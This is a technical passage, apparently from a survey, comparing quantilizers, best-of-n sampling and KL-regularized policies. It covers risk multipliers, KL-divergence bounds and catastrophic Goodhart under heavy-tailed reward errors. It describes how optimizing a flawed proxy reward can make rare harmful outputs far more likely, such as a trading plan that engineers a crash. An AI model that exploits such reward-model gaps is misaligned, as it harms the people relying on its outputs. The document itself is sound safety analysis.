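Comparing the two methods at equal average rank slightly favors the quantilizer, as the last row of the table shows. Best-of-100 has the higher average score because it returns the most extreme responses more often. To match that average score of 2.51, the quantilizer has to lower $q$ to about 0.0158, which raises its risk multiplier to 63 and its divergence to 4.15 nats. Its multiplier is still lower than that of best-of-100, as it must be by the optimality theorem, but by less than a factor of two.

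Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They analyse rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a fixed score. This is a quantilizer with a known threshold, where $q$ is the fraction of draws that reach that score. They plot both methods for a model with three possible responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and for a model with many improbable responses. In both cases, best-of-n has the higher win rate at a given divergence. They also note that rewind-and-repeat raises the score more for a given amount of compute, which matches the 50.5 draws in the table.

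They don't compare risk multipliers, and the ranking is reversed on that measure. They also give a convenient way to estimate the quantilizer's divergence when $q$ is unknown. If the method stops at draw $M$, the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M-1}$ equals $\ln(1/q)$ on average, so a builder can record how many draws each answer took and average these sums.

### Whether best-of-n is almost as good

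In a 2023 comment, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan sketched how to build a quantilizer from a language model. He also suggested taking the best of $N$ draws as a simpler method that is almost as good.

Chan is right that best-of-n is simpler, because a builder can send $n$ requests in parallel and return the answer with the highest score, without a pilot batch for each prompt. Chan's claim that it is "almost as good" also holds for most score distributions if the two methods have the same risk multiplier. Best-of-100 then has a win rate half a percentage point lower than the quantilizer's and, for normal scores, improves on the average draw by 6% less. The exception is a pass-or-fail task where about one draw in $n$ passes, since best-of-n then fails more than a third of the time and the quantilizer never fails.

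Best-of-n sampling is a weaker substitute for a quantilizer when someone needs a certain quality of output with as little risk as possible. At an average rank of 0.990, best-of-100 can do twice as much harm in the worst case as a quantilizer. This difference matters little if the builder knows the base distribution's harm rate only to within a factor of ten, but it matters more if the rate is well measured and the limit on harm is tight. In that case the builder can make more draws and pick at random among several of the best, which Chan also mentions. Picking from the top 20 of 1,000 draws gives an average rank of 0.9895 and a risk multiplier of 50, which halves the worst-case harm but takes ten times as many draws.

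Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive the quantilizer in a different way. They optimize a policy for proxy score, with a penalty on any probability it assigns beyond $M$ times the base probability. When the penalty is scaled to the largest possible score, the optimal policy samples from the top $1/M$ of the base distribution. They implement this by picking at random among the top $N/M$ of $N$ draws, and show that the average rank of the pick is at most $1/N$ below that of a true quantilizer.

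Their variant separates the number of draws from the risk multiplier. In best-of-n, every additional draw raises the multiplier, but in the variant $M$ alone sets it, so more draws don't weaken the guarantee. The two researchers still expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever that property isn't required, because their variant otherwise performs about as well and still requires choosing $M$. They also prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee on win rate that any method of this kind can offer. So they largely agree with Chan, although win rate barely reflects the rare, very harmful responses that quantilizers are meant to limit.

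### The formula for KL divergence is an upper bound

The figure of 3.62 nats for best-of-100 comes from a formula that appears in many papers on language models. Under the density $n\,u^{n-1}$, the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, and so the average logarithm of the density ratio is

$$\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although researchers commonly state it as an equality. The formula assumes that every draw has its own rank. A language model has a finite set of possible responses, and each one occupies an interval of ranks as wide as its probability. All the ranks in that interval correspond to the same text, so they share one density ratio, the average of $n\,u^{n-1}$ over the interval. Replacing varying ratios with their average can only lower the divergence.

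The counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, 0 and 1, and a reward that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability $2^{-n}$. As $n$ grows, best-of-n almost always returns 1, but that output is never more than twice as likely as under the base model. The true divergence therefore never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.62 nats at $n = 100$ and grows without limit.

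The formula is usually close to the true divergence for long answers. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the error is at most 0.00002 nats. The formula's assumption fails when the model is likely to produce the same answer twice in $n$ draws. If the highest-scoring response has probability $\varepsilon$ and $n\varepsilon$ is large, the formula overstates the divergence by roughly $\ln(n\varepsilon)$ or more.

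They propose an estimator that uses the base probability of the response that best-of-n returned, which a language model can report. If that probability is $\varepsilon$, the estimate is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right) + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second term treats the returned response as a single block at the top of the ranking, and the first treats everything below it as continuous. The estimate never exceeds the old formula's value, and for very small $\varepsilon$ it reduces to that formula. In the two-output example, where $\varepsilon$ is always one half, the estimate approaches the correct limit of $\ln 2$. For best-of-10 over the trading plans, the true divergence is 1.38 nats, the estimator averages 1.39 and the old formula gives 1.40.

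Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. Individual estimates can vary a lot when the highest-scoring responses have very different probabilities. One of their artificial examples has five possible responses, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000. The true divergence levels off early, then rises again around $n = 10{,}000$, when the best response starts to appear.

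They also tested the estimator on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, using the response's likelihood or its brevity as the reward. For "What is the capital of France?", which has few plausible answers, the formula was already far from accurate at about $n = 20$, while the estimator stayed close to a better upper bound. They picked these prompts by hand, so the results show that the problem occurs in a real model but don't measure how common it is.

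The win rate of $n/(n+1)$ is also an upper bound. If best-of-n takes $n$ draws and the base model takes one, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so without ties the base model wins one time in $n+1$. Ties count as half a win, which can lower best-of-n's win rate below $n/(n+1)$. In the two-output example, the true win rate approaches 75% as $n$ grows, because best-of-n almost always returns 1 and the base model matches it half the time. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the true win rate is at most $(n-1)\delta/2$ below $n/(n+1)$.

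From these results they conclude that best-of-n can achieve very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence with $n$ below 1,000. The bounds are a win rate of 90.9% and a divergence of 1.40 nats at $n = 10$, 99.0% and 3.62 nats at $n = 100$, and 99.9% and 5.91 nats at $n = 1{,}000$. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws adds less than one percentage point to the win rate, but it also raises the risk multiplier from 100 to 1,000, which the trade-off between win rate and divergence doesn't include.

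### Repeated answers and ties

When the highest-scoring response has a large base probability $p$, neither method can make it more than $1/p$ times as likely, because no probability exceeds 1. If a model answers "Paris" 90% of the time and the reward model gives that answer the highest score, best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer both return it practically every time, with a density ratio of about 1.11. But a builder who knows the quantilizer's score threshold can stop at the first "Paris", after 1.1 draws on average, while best-of-100 makes all 100 draws.

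Sessa and colleagues give an exact expression for best-of-N that separates out the effect of drawing the same response more than once. The density ratio is the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher than the response, raised to the power $N-1$, times a correction factor between 1 and $N$. The factor is close to $N$ for a good response that the model rarely produces, and smaller for one that it produces often.

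Different responses can also have the same score, for example when a checker only reports pass or fail. Suppose that 20% of draws pass. If best-of-100 chooses at random among the passing draws, each passing response becomes 5 times as likely as in a single draw. A 0.01-quantilizer that shares probability among tied responses in proportion to their base probability also has a ratio of 5. If either method breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as always taking the longest response, the ratio can rise to 100 for responses that the rule favours. The bound of 100 still holds, but the higher ratio adds risk without improving the proxy score. Sriraman and Block specify random tie-breaking in their variant.

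A harmful action could also appear in thousands of trivially different versions. Both methods' bounds would still hold, because they depend on the total base probability of the harmful set, not on how many responses it contains. But the variation can greatly change the measured KL divergence. Suppose the model with two outputs expresses each in a billion equally likely wordings, all with slightly different scores, and every wording of 1 scores higher than every wording of 0. Best-of-100 still returns some version of 1 almost every time, as before. But its divergence rises from 0.69 nats to 3.62, and its risk multiplier rises from 2 to 100, because it now also selects among the wordings.

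## What a limit on KL divergence does and does not guarantee

Developers who train a language model to score well on a reward model usually penalize it for drifting from the base model it started as. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence from the base model's distribution. This resembles a quantilizer's cap on the density ratio, but KL divergence is an average of the ratio's logarithm. That average can stay low even when training makes one rare output hundreds of thousands of times as likely as it was under the base model.

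### The KL-regularized policy

For a single prompt, this kind of training looks for the distribution over responses $\pi$, or *policy*, that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of one nat of divergence in units of proxy score. The solution multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the score and rescales so that the total is 1:

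$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{D(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b D(b)\,e^{U(b)/\beta}.$$

This is the *KL-regularized policy*. To check that it is the best, one can solve the formula for $U(a)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi_\beta$ are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi_\beta$. Therefore, no policy that diverges from $D$ by as much as $\pi_\beta$ does, or less, can have a higher average score than $\pi_\beta$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) adds that near-optimal policies must resemble $\pi_\beta$. If a policy stays within the KL limit and its average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, its divergence from $\pi_\beta$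 is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$.

In the example of the ten trading plans, the 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of 2.30 nats. A KL-regularized policy has the same divergence when $\beta$ is about 14. Its average proxy score is then 76, compared with 62 for the quantilizer, but it chooses plan A, the engineered crash, 54% of the time instead of 10%, and its average hidden cost is 163 instead of 34.

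### Three ways to weight the base distribution

The quantilizer, best-of-n sampling and the KL-regularized policy all multiply base probabilities by a weight that never falls as the score rises. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* puts best-of-n's power weight and the KL-regularized policy's exponential weight in one such family, and the quantilizer's weight, a step function, fits the same description.

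| Method | Shape of the weight | Density ratio | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Step | $1/q$ above the threshold, 0 below | $1/q$ |
| Best-of-n | Power of rank $u$ | $n\,u^{n-1}$ | $n$ |
| KL-regularized policy | Exponential of score | $e^{U/\beta}/Z$ | $e^{U_{\max}/\beta}/Z$ |

The step is optimal under a cap on the density ratio, as Taylor proved. A KL penalty doesn't cap the ratio, but the penalty per unit of probability rises with the ratio's logarithm. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 adds 2.3 nats per unit of probability, as does raising it from 100,000 to a million. The optimal policy under a KL penalty can therefore assign an enormous ratio to an output whose score is far above the rest.

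If $\bar U$ is the policy's own average score, the formula for $\pi_\beta$ gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{D(a)} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,D) + \frac{U(a) - \bar U}{\beta}.$$

An output with exactly the average score has a density ratio of $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the ratio grows exponentially from there.

### How close best-of-n comes to the KL-optimal policy

When the proxy score is the rank, the average score is the win rate. The KL-regularized policy then has density $c\,e^{cu}/(e^c-1)$ at rank $u$, where $c = 1/\beta$. With $c = 101$, its average rank is $100/101$, or 0.990, and its divergence is $\ln 101 - 1 = 3.61512$ nats. Best-of-100 has the same average rank and, by the usual formula, a divergence of 3.61517 nats. The two policies are nearly the same even at the top rank, where their density ratios are 101 and 100.

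The close agreement between best-of-100 and exponential weighting depends on using rank as the score. If scores instead follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, exponential weighting shifts the distribution up by $1/\beta$ without changing its width, and its KL divergence from the base distribution is $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats. At 3.615 nats, the divergence of best-of-100, the shift is 2.69 standard deviations, while best-of-100 averages 2.51. The divergence of best-of-100 from the exponentially weighted policy is then 0.49 nats, compared with 0.00005 nats when the score is the rank.

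Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for a single-token output without ties, the two methods match exactly when the score is a constant plus $\beta(n-1)\ln u$, which makes $e^{U/\beta}$ proportional to $u^{n-1}$. Such a score levels off toward a maximum, whereas a normally distributed score has no upper limit. With a finite vocabulary of equally likely tokens, the match is only approximate, and the remaining divergence shrinks as the inverse square of the vocabulary size.

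For long outputs, Yang and colleagues assume that the model draws each token independently and that the score is a sum over tokens. They let the number of samples $n$ grow with the output length $m$ as $n = e^{m\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted divergence per token. The divergence of best-of-n from the KL-optimal policy, divided by $m$, then goes to zero as $m$ grows. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this result to models in which each token depends on recent ones, provided the score is still a sum over adjacent tokens.

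The number of draws these theorems require soon becomes impractical. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer needs about 22,000 draws, and at 0.1 nats per token it needs $e^{100}$. Yang and colleagues also compared the methods numerically without letting the number of draws grow in this way. With randomly generated base distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence of best-of-n from the KL-optimal policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

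A bound for finite $n$ would be more useful, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives one for scores between $-M$ and $M$:

$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,\frac{M}{\beta}\left(e^{2M/\beta}-1\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

But this bound is too loose to show that the methods are close. It applies to a KL-regularized policy with a divergence of $\ln n$, which requires $2M/\beta$ to be at least $\ln n$. For $n = 100$, the bound is therefore at least 57 nats, and it grows with $n$.

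Even a close match in KL divergence between best-of-n and the KL-regularized policy mostly concerns typical outputs. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the two methods also agree on rare outputs, meaning that the probabilities of unusual scores shrink at the same exponential rate under both as answers get longer. This can't be right for unusually high scores. Best-of-n never multiplies an answer's probability by more than $e^{m\delta}$, whereas the KL-regularized policy multiplies it by $e^{m\delta + (U-\bar U)/\beta}$. If an answer's score $U$ exceeds the average $\bar U$ by a fixed amount per token, the extra factor $e^{(U-\bar U)/\beta}$ grows exponentially with the answer's length.

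### A one-in-a-million output at 3.6 nats

Suppose a group of harmful outputs has a total base probability of one in a million and the reward model scores them highest. We can compare how often different methods return one of these outputs at a divergence of about 3.6 nats.

Best-of-100 makes a harmful output at most 100 times as likely, so its probability is at most $100 \times 10^{-6}$, or 0.01%. A quantilizer with $q = e^{-3.6}$, or 2.7%, has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats and a density ratio of 37. It returns a harmful output with probability 0.0037%.

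If the scores are again normal with standard deviation 1, the top millionth of the base distribution begins 4.75 above the mean. A KL-regularized policy with a divergence of 3.6 nats shifts the bell curve up by $\sqrt{2\times3.6} = 2.68$, so the threshold is only 2.07 standard deviations above the new mean. The probability of exceeding it is 1.9%, about 19,000 times the base probability.

The KL limit alone permits much more. Let $p$ be the base probability of the harmful group and $P$ its probability under the new policy. The cheapest way to reach $P$ is to scale up all harmful outputs by one factor and scale down all other outputs by another. The divergence is then

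$$P\ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$ and $P = 0.305$, the first term is 3.85 and the second is $-0.25$, so their sum is 3.60 nats. A policy can therefore stay within the limit while returning a harmful output about 31% of the time.

| Policy with a divergence of about 3.6 nats | Largest density ratio | Average score, if scores are normal | Probability of a harmful output |
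|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q = 2.7\%$ | 37 | 2.30 | 0.0037% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.01% |
| KL-regularized, normal scores | no limit | 2.68 | 1.9% |
| Most harmful policy within the limit | 305,000 | 1.51 | 31% |

The KL-regularized policy improves on best-of-100 by only 0.17 standard deviations of score, but it is about 190 times as likely to return a harmful output. The policy in the last row has a low average score, so optimizing a normally distributed score would not produce it. But if the reward model gave every harmless output the same score and every harmful one a score $13\beta$ higher, KL regularization would produce exactly that policy.

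Under a KL limit, making harmful outputs rarer in the base distribution helps little. If their base probability falls to one in a trillion, the cap on the density ratio limits their probability under best-of-100 to one in ten billion, while the KL limit still allows a probability of 14.5%. To guarantee the same 0.01% ceiling as best-of-100 for an output with a base probability of one in a million, a KL limit would have to be 0.00036 nats, which allows the mean of a normally distributed score to rise by only 0.03 standard deviations.

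Divergences between these two extremes are also possible. Mroueh derives bounds for best-of-n on the Rényi divergences, a family with an order $\alpha$ that controls how heavily large density ratios count. At order 1, the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence, and as the order grows, it approaches the logarithm of the risk multiplier. Order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, which some training methods penalize instead of KL. A limit of $R$ on the divergence of order $\alpha$ keeps the harmful probability below

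$$(p\,e^R)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

For best-of-100, the divergence of order 10 is at most 4.35 nats. This bound alone implies that best-of-100 returns the one-in-a-million output with a probability of at most 0.02%.

A KL limit does restrict the average of any quantity with thin tails. If a quantity's tails under the base distribution are no heavier than those of a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, Mroueh shows that no policy can raise its average by more than

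$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

This explains why researchers keep finding that the average reward grows with the square root of the divergence, and why a better training algorithm can't exceed that curve. The same inequality applies to the hidden cost. If the cost is the sum of many small faults, such as slightly wrong facts, a limit of 3.6 nats keeps its average within 2.68 standard deviations of the base average. This guarantee requires knowing something about the tail of the hidden cost, whereas a quantilizer's bound requires only the average. If a designer knows only the average, a KL limit provides no worst-case bound, because the cost may be concentrated in an output so rare that a model can make it many times more likely while adding few nats to the divergence.

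In practice, the limit is looser still. Mroueh's statement of the training problem limits the average divergence over prompts, not the divergence on each one. An average of 3.6 nats over 1,000 prompts would allow 3,600 nats on one prompt if the other 999 did not change, and with 3,600 nats the model could return almost any output to that prompt every time. Developers must also estimate the divergence from a finite number of outputs. *BoNBoN Alignment* warns that a model trained against such an estimate may exploit its errors, and reports large differences in response length that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

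### The cost of sampling from a KL-regularized policy

A builder could also imitate a KL-regularized policy without training a new model, by sampling from the base distribution. Rejection sampling reproduces the policy exactly, but the average number of draws it needs equals the policy's largest density ratio to the base distribution, which is 54 in the trading example. For normally distributed scores, this ratio has no maximum, so exact rejection sampling can't be used.

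A common estimate is that approximate methods need about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ draws. This is the density ratio of an output with the policy's average score, so the builder can expect about one such output in that many draws. A KL divergence of 3.6 nats, for example, requires about 37 draws. The estimate is exact for a quantilizer, because all its outputs share the same ratio, but with an exponential weight the approximation only starts to work at that number of draws.

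A method that makes $K$ draws on average can't return outputs from a set $S$ with probability greater than $K\,D(S)$. If the target policy gives $S$ more probability than that, the imitation must fall short by at least the difference. This bound on the shortfall is largest when $S$ contains every output whose density under the target policy is more than $K$ times its density under $D$. For a normally distributed score and a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, the shortfall is at least 0.37 with 37 draws, 0.06 with 1,000 and 0.009 with 10,000. The shortfall is in the highest-scoring outputs, so the imitation is also safer than the target policy. With 1,000 draws, it can return the one-in-a-million harmful output at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the target policy.

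*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a simple approximate method. It makes $n$ draws from the base distribution and then picks one of them at random with probability proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. When $\beta$ is very large, every draw is equally likely to win, and the method imitates the base distribution. For a fixed $\beta$, its output distribution $P_n$ approaches the KL-regularized policy as $n$ grows:

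$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,P_n) \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{v}{n}\right),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the policy's density ratio under the base distribution. For large $n$ the bound is about $v/n$, and a matching lower bound shows that no faster rate is possible in general.

The constant $v$ can be large. For a normal score it is $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, or about 1,340 when the KL divergence is 3.6 nats. The bound is then 0.85 nats with 1,000 draws and 0.13 nats with 10,000. The number of draws needed to guarantee a close match this way therefore grows as $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

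In an example with three possible outputs, ordinary best-of-n stayed noticeably below the best trade-off between reward and divergence until $n$ reached about 50. Soft best-of-n, with $\beta$ adjusted, came close to that trade-off for every $n$.

Soft best-of-n also limits the density ratio. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1 its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most the logarithm of

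$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

The same expression caps every density ratio, because an output is most likely to be selected when it scores 1 and all the other draws score 0. With $\beta = 0.25$, the cap is 36 for 100 draws and 52 for 1,000, and it never exceeds $e^4$, about 55. As long as the scores have a fixed range, a builder can therefore add draws to improve the approximation without raising the risk multiplier indefinitely.

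### When errors in the score have heavy tails

Reward models often have no fixed range. If the score is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, then $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$. The KL-regularized policy then does not exist, because for any policy, another does better on the training objective.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, then for any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying under the limit. This policy makes scores above some very high threshold slightly more common and otherwise behaves like the base distribution.

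Suppose a score exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1, so that its average is 1.5. A policy can add 150 to the average score by raising the probability of a score above one million from $10^{-18}$ to one in 10,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. Raising the probability of a score above one billion to one in ten million also adds 150, with a KL divergence of less than 0.000005 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer can't raise the average this much because its density ratio is at most 100, and its average score is 7.

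Kwa and colleagues model the proxy score as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base distribution can have an enormous proxy score but an average true value no better than the base distribution's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. It also applies to language models that generate text one token at a time, provided the score depends only on the finished text.

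Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that, like a quantilizer, takes a random output whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected outputs falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score is then most likely due to a huge error. The quantilizer's bound on hidden cost still holds, but with a very small $q$ the agent accepts more risk for almost no gain in true value.

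If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimizing the proxy score also optimizes the true value, because the exponential weight splits into one factor for the true value and one for the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value grows without limit as $\beta$ falls, provided the true value has no upper limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the paper acknowledges that real reward models seem to violate it. In its counterexample, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. The score equals the true value except when that value is between $-1$ and 1, where the score has a normal error with variance 4. Although the error averages zero at every true value, selecting for ever higher scores mostly finds outputs in that range with large positive errors. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true value. A direct calculation gives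 1, because higher scores still favour the top of the range. Either way, further selection eventually stops helping.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model built on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores were roughly normal and Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama 7B chat model, Starling's scores were also close to normal. These samples were too small to show much about one-in-a-million outputs, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one they found scored 1.9 points above the average, and the Llama model gave it a log-probability of about $-1{,}340$. Returning it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart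 in that model, although a stronger search might find something worse.

They also don't claim that training would necessarily find the harmful policies, even if such policies exist. With a fixed penalty, they think the score and the divergence would more likely increase together. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, where a model may be able to raise its score more by making rare errors more extreme than by improving its answers.

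Bounding the score prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but the choice of bound can create other problems. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped profits gets no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses. Replacing each score with its rank under the base distribution also bounds it, and Aminian and colleagues assume scores of this kind. The KL-regularized policy then has a largest density ratio of about $1/\beta$, or 101 in the comparison with best-of-100. This cap holds for the exact optimum, but a trained model close to that optimum in KL divergence can still exceed it on rare outputs.

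## Ways to reduce the cost and their effect on the safety bound

A 0.01-quantilizer generates about 100 complete answers for each one it returns. Researchers have found procedures that need less computation, most of them for best-of-n sampling, by using more information than the scores of complete answers. Some stop weak drafts early or draw fewer samples on easy prompts, and these still limit the density ratio. Building an answer from selected pieces, or training a model to produce selected answers directly, reduces computation further but allows much larger density ratios.

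### Halting weak drafts

A reward model can score an answer before the language model has finished generating it. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, found that these early scores predict the final ones fairly well, even though reward models are normally trained on complete responses. In one example, they generated 1,000 responses with Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each one at 256 tokens. Stopping every response whose score at that point was below the eventual winner's would have returned the same answer and saved about 85.5% of the tokens.

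In practice, nobody knows the winner's early score in advance, so speculative rejection starts with a very large batch of drafts and generates until the GPU's memory is nearly full. It then scores the drafts, stops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores and continues the rest, repeating this whenever memory runs short. It returns the highest-scoring completed answer. With the base version of Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a score that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match, with a similar delay.

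The saving was smaller for the chat version, whose shorter answers left fewer opportunities to halt drafts. Some of the saving may come from better software, because Sun and colleagues ran best-of-n with a standard library function and speculative rejection with their own optimized system. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, speculative rejection on Llama-3-8B beat best-of-120 74% of the time, while best-of-3,840 beat it 59% of the time. On Mistral-7B, best-of-3,840 did better than speculative rejection, with 76% to 69%.

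If the builder finished all the halted drafts, each would be an independent draw from the base distribution, and the method would still return one of them. The risk multiplier is therefore at most $N$, the number of drafts started, because it can't exceed the average number of draws. But $N$ no longer measures the compute. In the example with 1,000 responses, halting reduces the compute to that of about 145 complete answers, while the bound stays at 1,000.

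In speculative rejection, the available memory and the prompt length determine $N$, which can be as large as 5,000. A provider that moves to a larger GPU may therefore weaken its safety bound without intending to. The provider can prevent this by setting $N$ itself.

A quantilizer can also halt weak drafts early. If it starts $N$ drafts and picks at random among the best $k$ that it completes, its risk multiplier is still at most $N/k$. If it instead draws drafts until one passes a known threshold, halting drafts that would have passed raises the multiplier. Suppose that a 0.01-quantilizer checks each draft at a quarter of its full length and halts 90% of them, including half of those that would have passed. It then starts 200 drafts per answer on average, generating about as much text as 65 complete answers, and its risk multiplier is 200 instead of 100. Sun and colleagues suggest training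 reward models to predict the final score from a partial answer, which would reduce these mistakes.

### Changing the number of draws

Some prompts benefit from more draws than others. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) divides a fixed budget of draws among a batch of prompts in two stages. It first makes a few draws on every prompt to estimate each prompt's score distribution. It then assigns the remaining draws one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain in its top score. It finishes this assignment before making any of those draws, so the draws within each stage can run in parallel.

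In their illustration, a draw succeeds 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% of the time on the other, and the budget is 50 draws. If each prompt gets 25 draws, an average of 1.72 prompts have at least one success. If each gets 10 draws and the remaining 30 go to a prompt that still has no success, the average rises to 1.87. In tests on 12 pairs of language model and reward model, the method consistently beat an equal split of the same budget and was competitive with an equal split of a budget 20% larger.

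The risk multiplier on each prompt is at most the average number of draws on that prompt, so this limit is higher for hard prompts. In the illustration, the harder prompt gets 40 draws about 60% of the time. If the base distribution has the same average hidden harm on every prompt, the bound on total harm depends only on the total number of draws, so shifting draws to harder prompts doesn't change it. The bound gets worse if the base model is more often harmful on the prompts that get extra draws. A builder can prevent this by capping the draws per prompt.

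A system can also stop sampling once it has a good enough answer. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats this as the Pandora's box problem from economics, in which someone pays to open boxes with random prizes and may keep one prize. When all the draws come from one model with a known score distribution, the best strategy is to draw until a score exceeds a fixed threshold, set where the expected improvement from another draw equals its cost. This strategy is a quantilizer with a known threshold, although its purpose is to save money, not to provide safety.

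*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) derives how much this can save when the score is the rank. With $N$ draws on average, the optimal strategy reaches an average rank of $1 - 1/(2N)$. It therefore matches best-of-n while saving a fraction

$$\frac12 - \frac{1}{2n}$$

of the draws. For $n = 100$ it needs 50.5 draws, as in the earlier comparison at equal average rank, and its risk multiplier falls from 100 to 50.5 as well. No rule for when to stop can save more on this measure. In practice the score distribution is unknown, and *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* notes that no single strategy can stay within a fixed distance of the optimum for every possible distribution.

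Stopping early requires a standard for "good enough", which ordinary reward models lack because they learn only which of two responses is better. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let annotators reject every response to a prompt, so their reward model also learns the threshold for an acceptable response. Their system then draws small batches until one contains an acceptable response. On a film-review sentiment task, the version tuned for speed was over 22% faster than best-of-n on average. A version tuned for reliability let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses, partly because it could return no answer and refer the question to a person.

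If a system refuses to answer when the reward model accepts none of its draws, the safety bound depends on whether refusals are counted. Suppose the reward model accepts one response in 1,000 and the system makes at most 32 draws. It then answers about 3% of questions, and among those answers each accepted response is 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Over all questions, including those it refuses, the multiplier is below 32. A provider should therefore check whether its harm limit applies per question or per answer.

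### Selecting piece by piece

Larger savings are possible if the system selects each part of an answer before writing the next. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a *prefix scorer*, which estimates the average final score the base model would reach by continuing from a partial answer. Their blockwise version of best-of-n generates $n$ candidates for the next block of text, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and repeats this from the chosen block until the answer ends. This generates about as much text as $n$ complete answers, and users can start reading after the first block.

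Mudgal and colleagues report that blockwise selection achieves the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. Beirami and colleagues repeat the claim for the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but this is not independent confirmation because Ahmad Beirami worked on both papers. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar advantage on 1,024 prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. With four candidates for each 16-token block, blockwise methods had a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 over whole 256-token answers.

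Suppose that an answer has ten blocks with independent, normally distributed scores, and that the prefix scorer makes no errors. Choosing the better of two candidates at every block raises the total by 1.78 standard deviations. This is about as much as best-of-17 over complete answers, but it requires generating only as much text as two answers. The saving seems to arise because two candidates at each of ten positions can combine into 1,024 different sequences, so the method searches far more answers than it generates.

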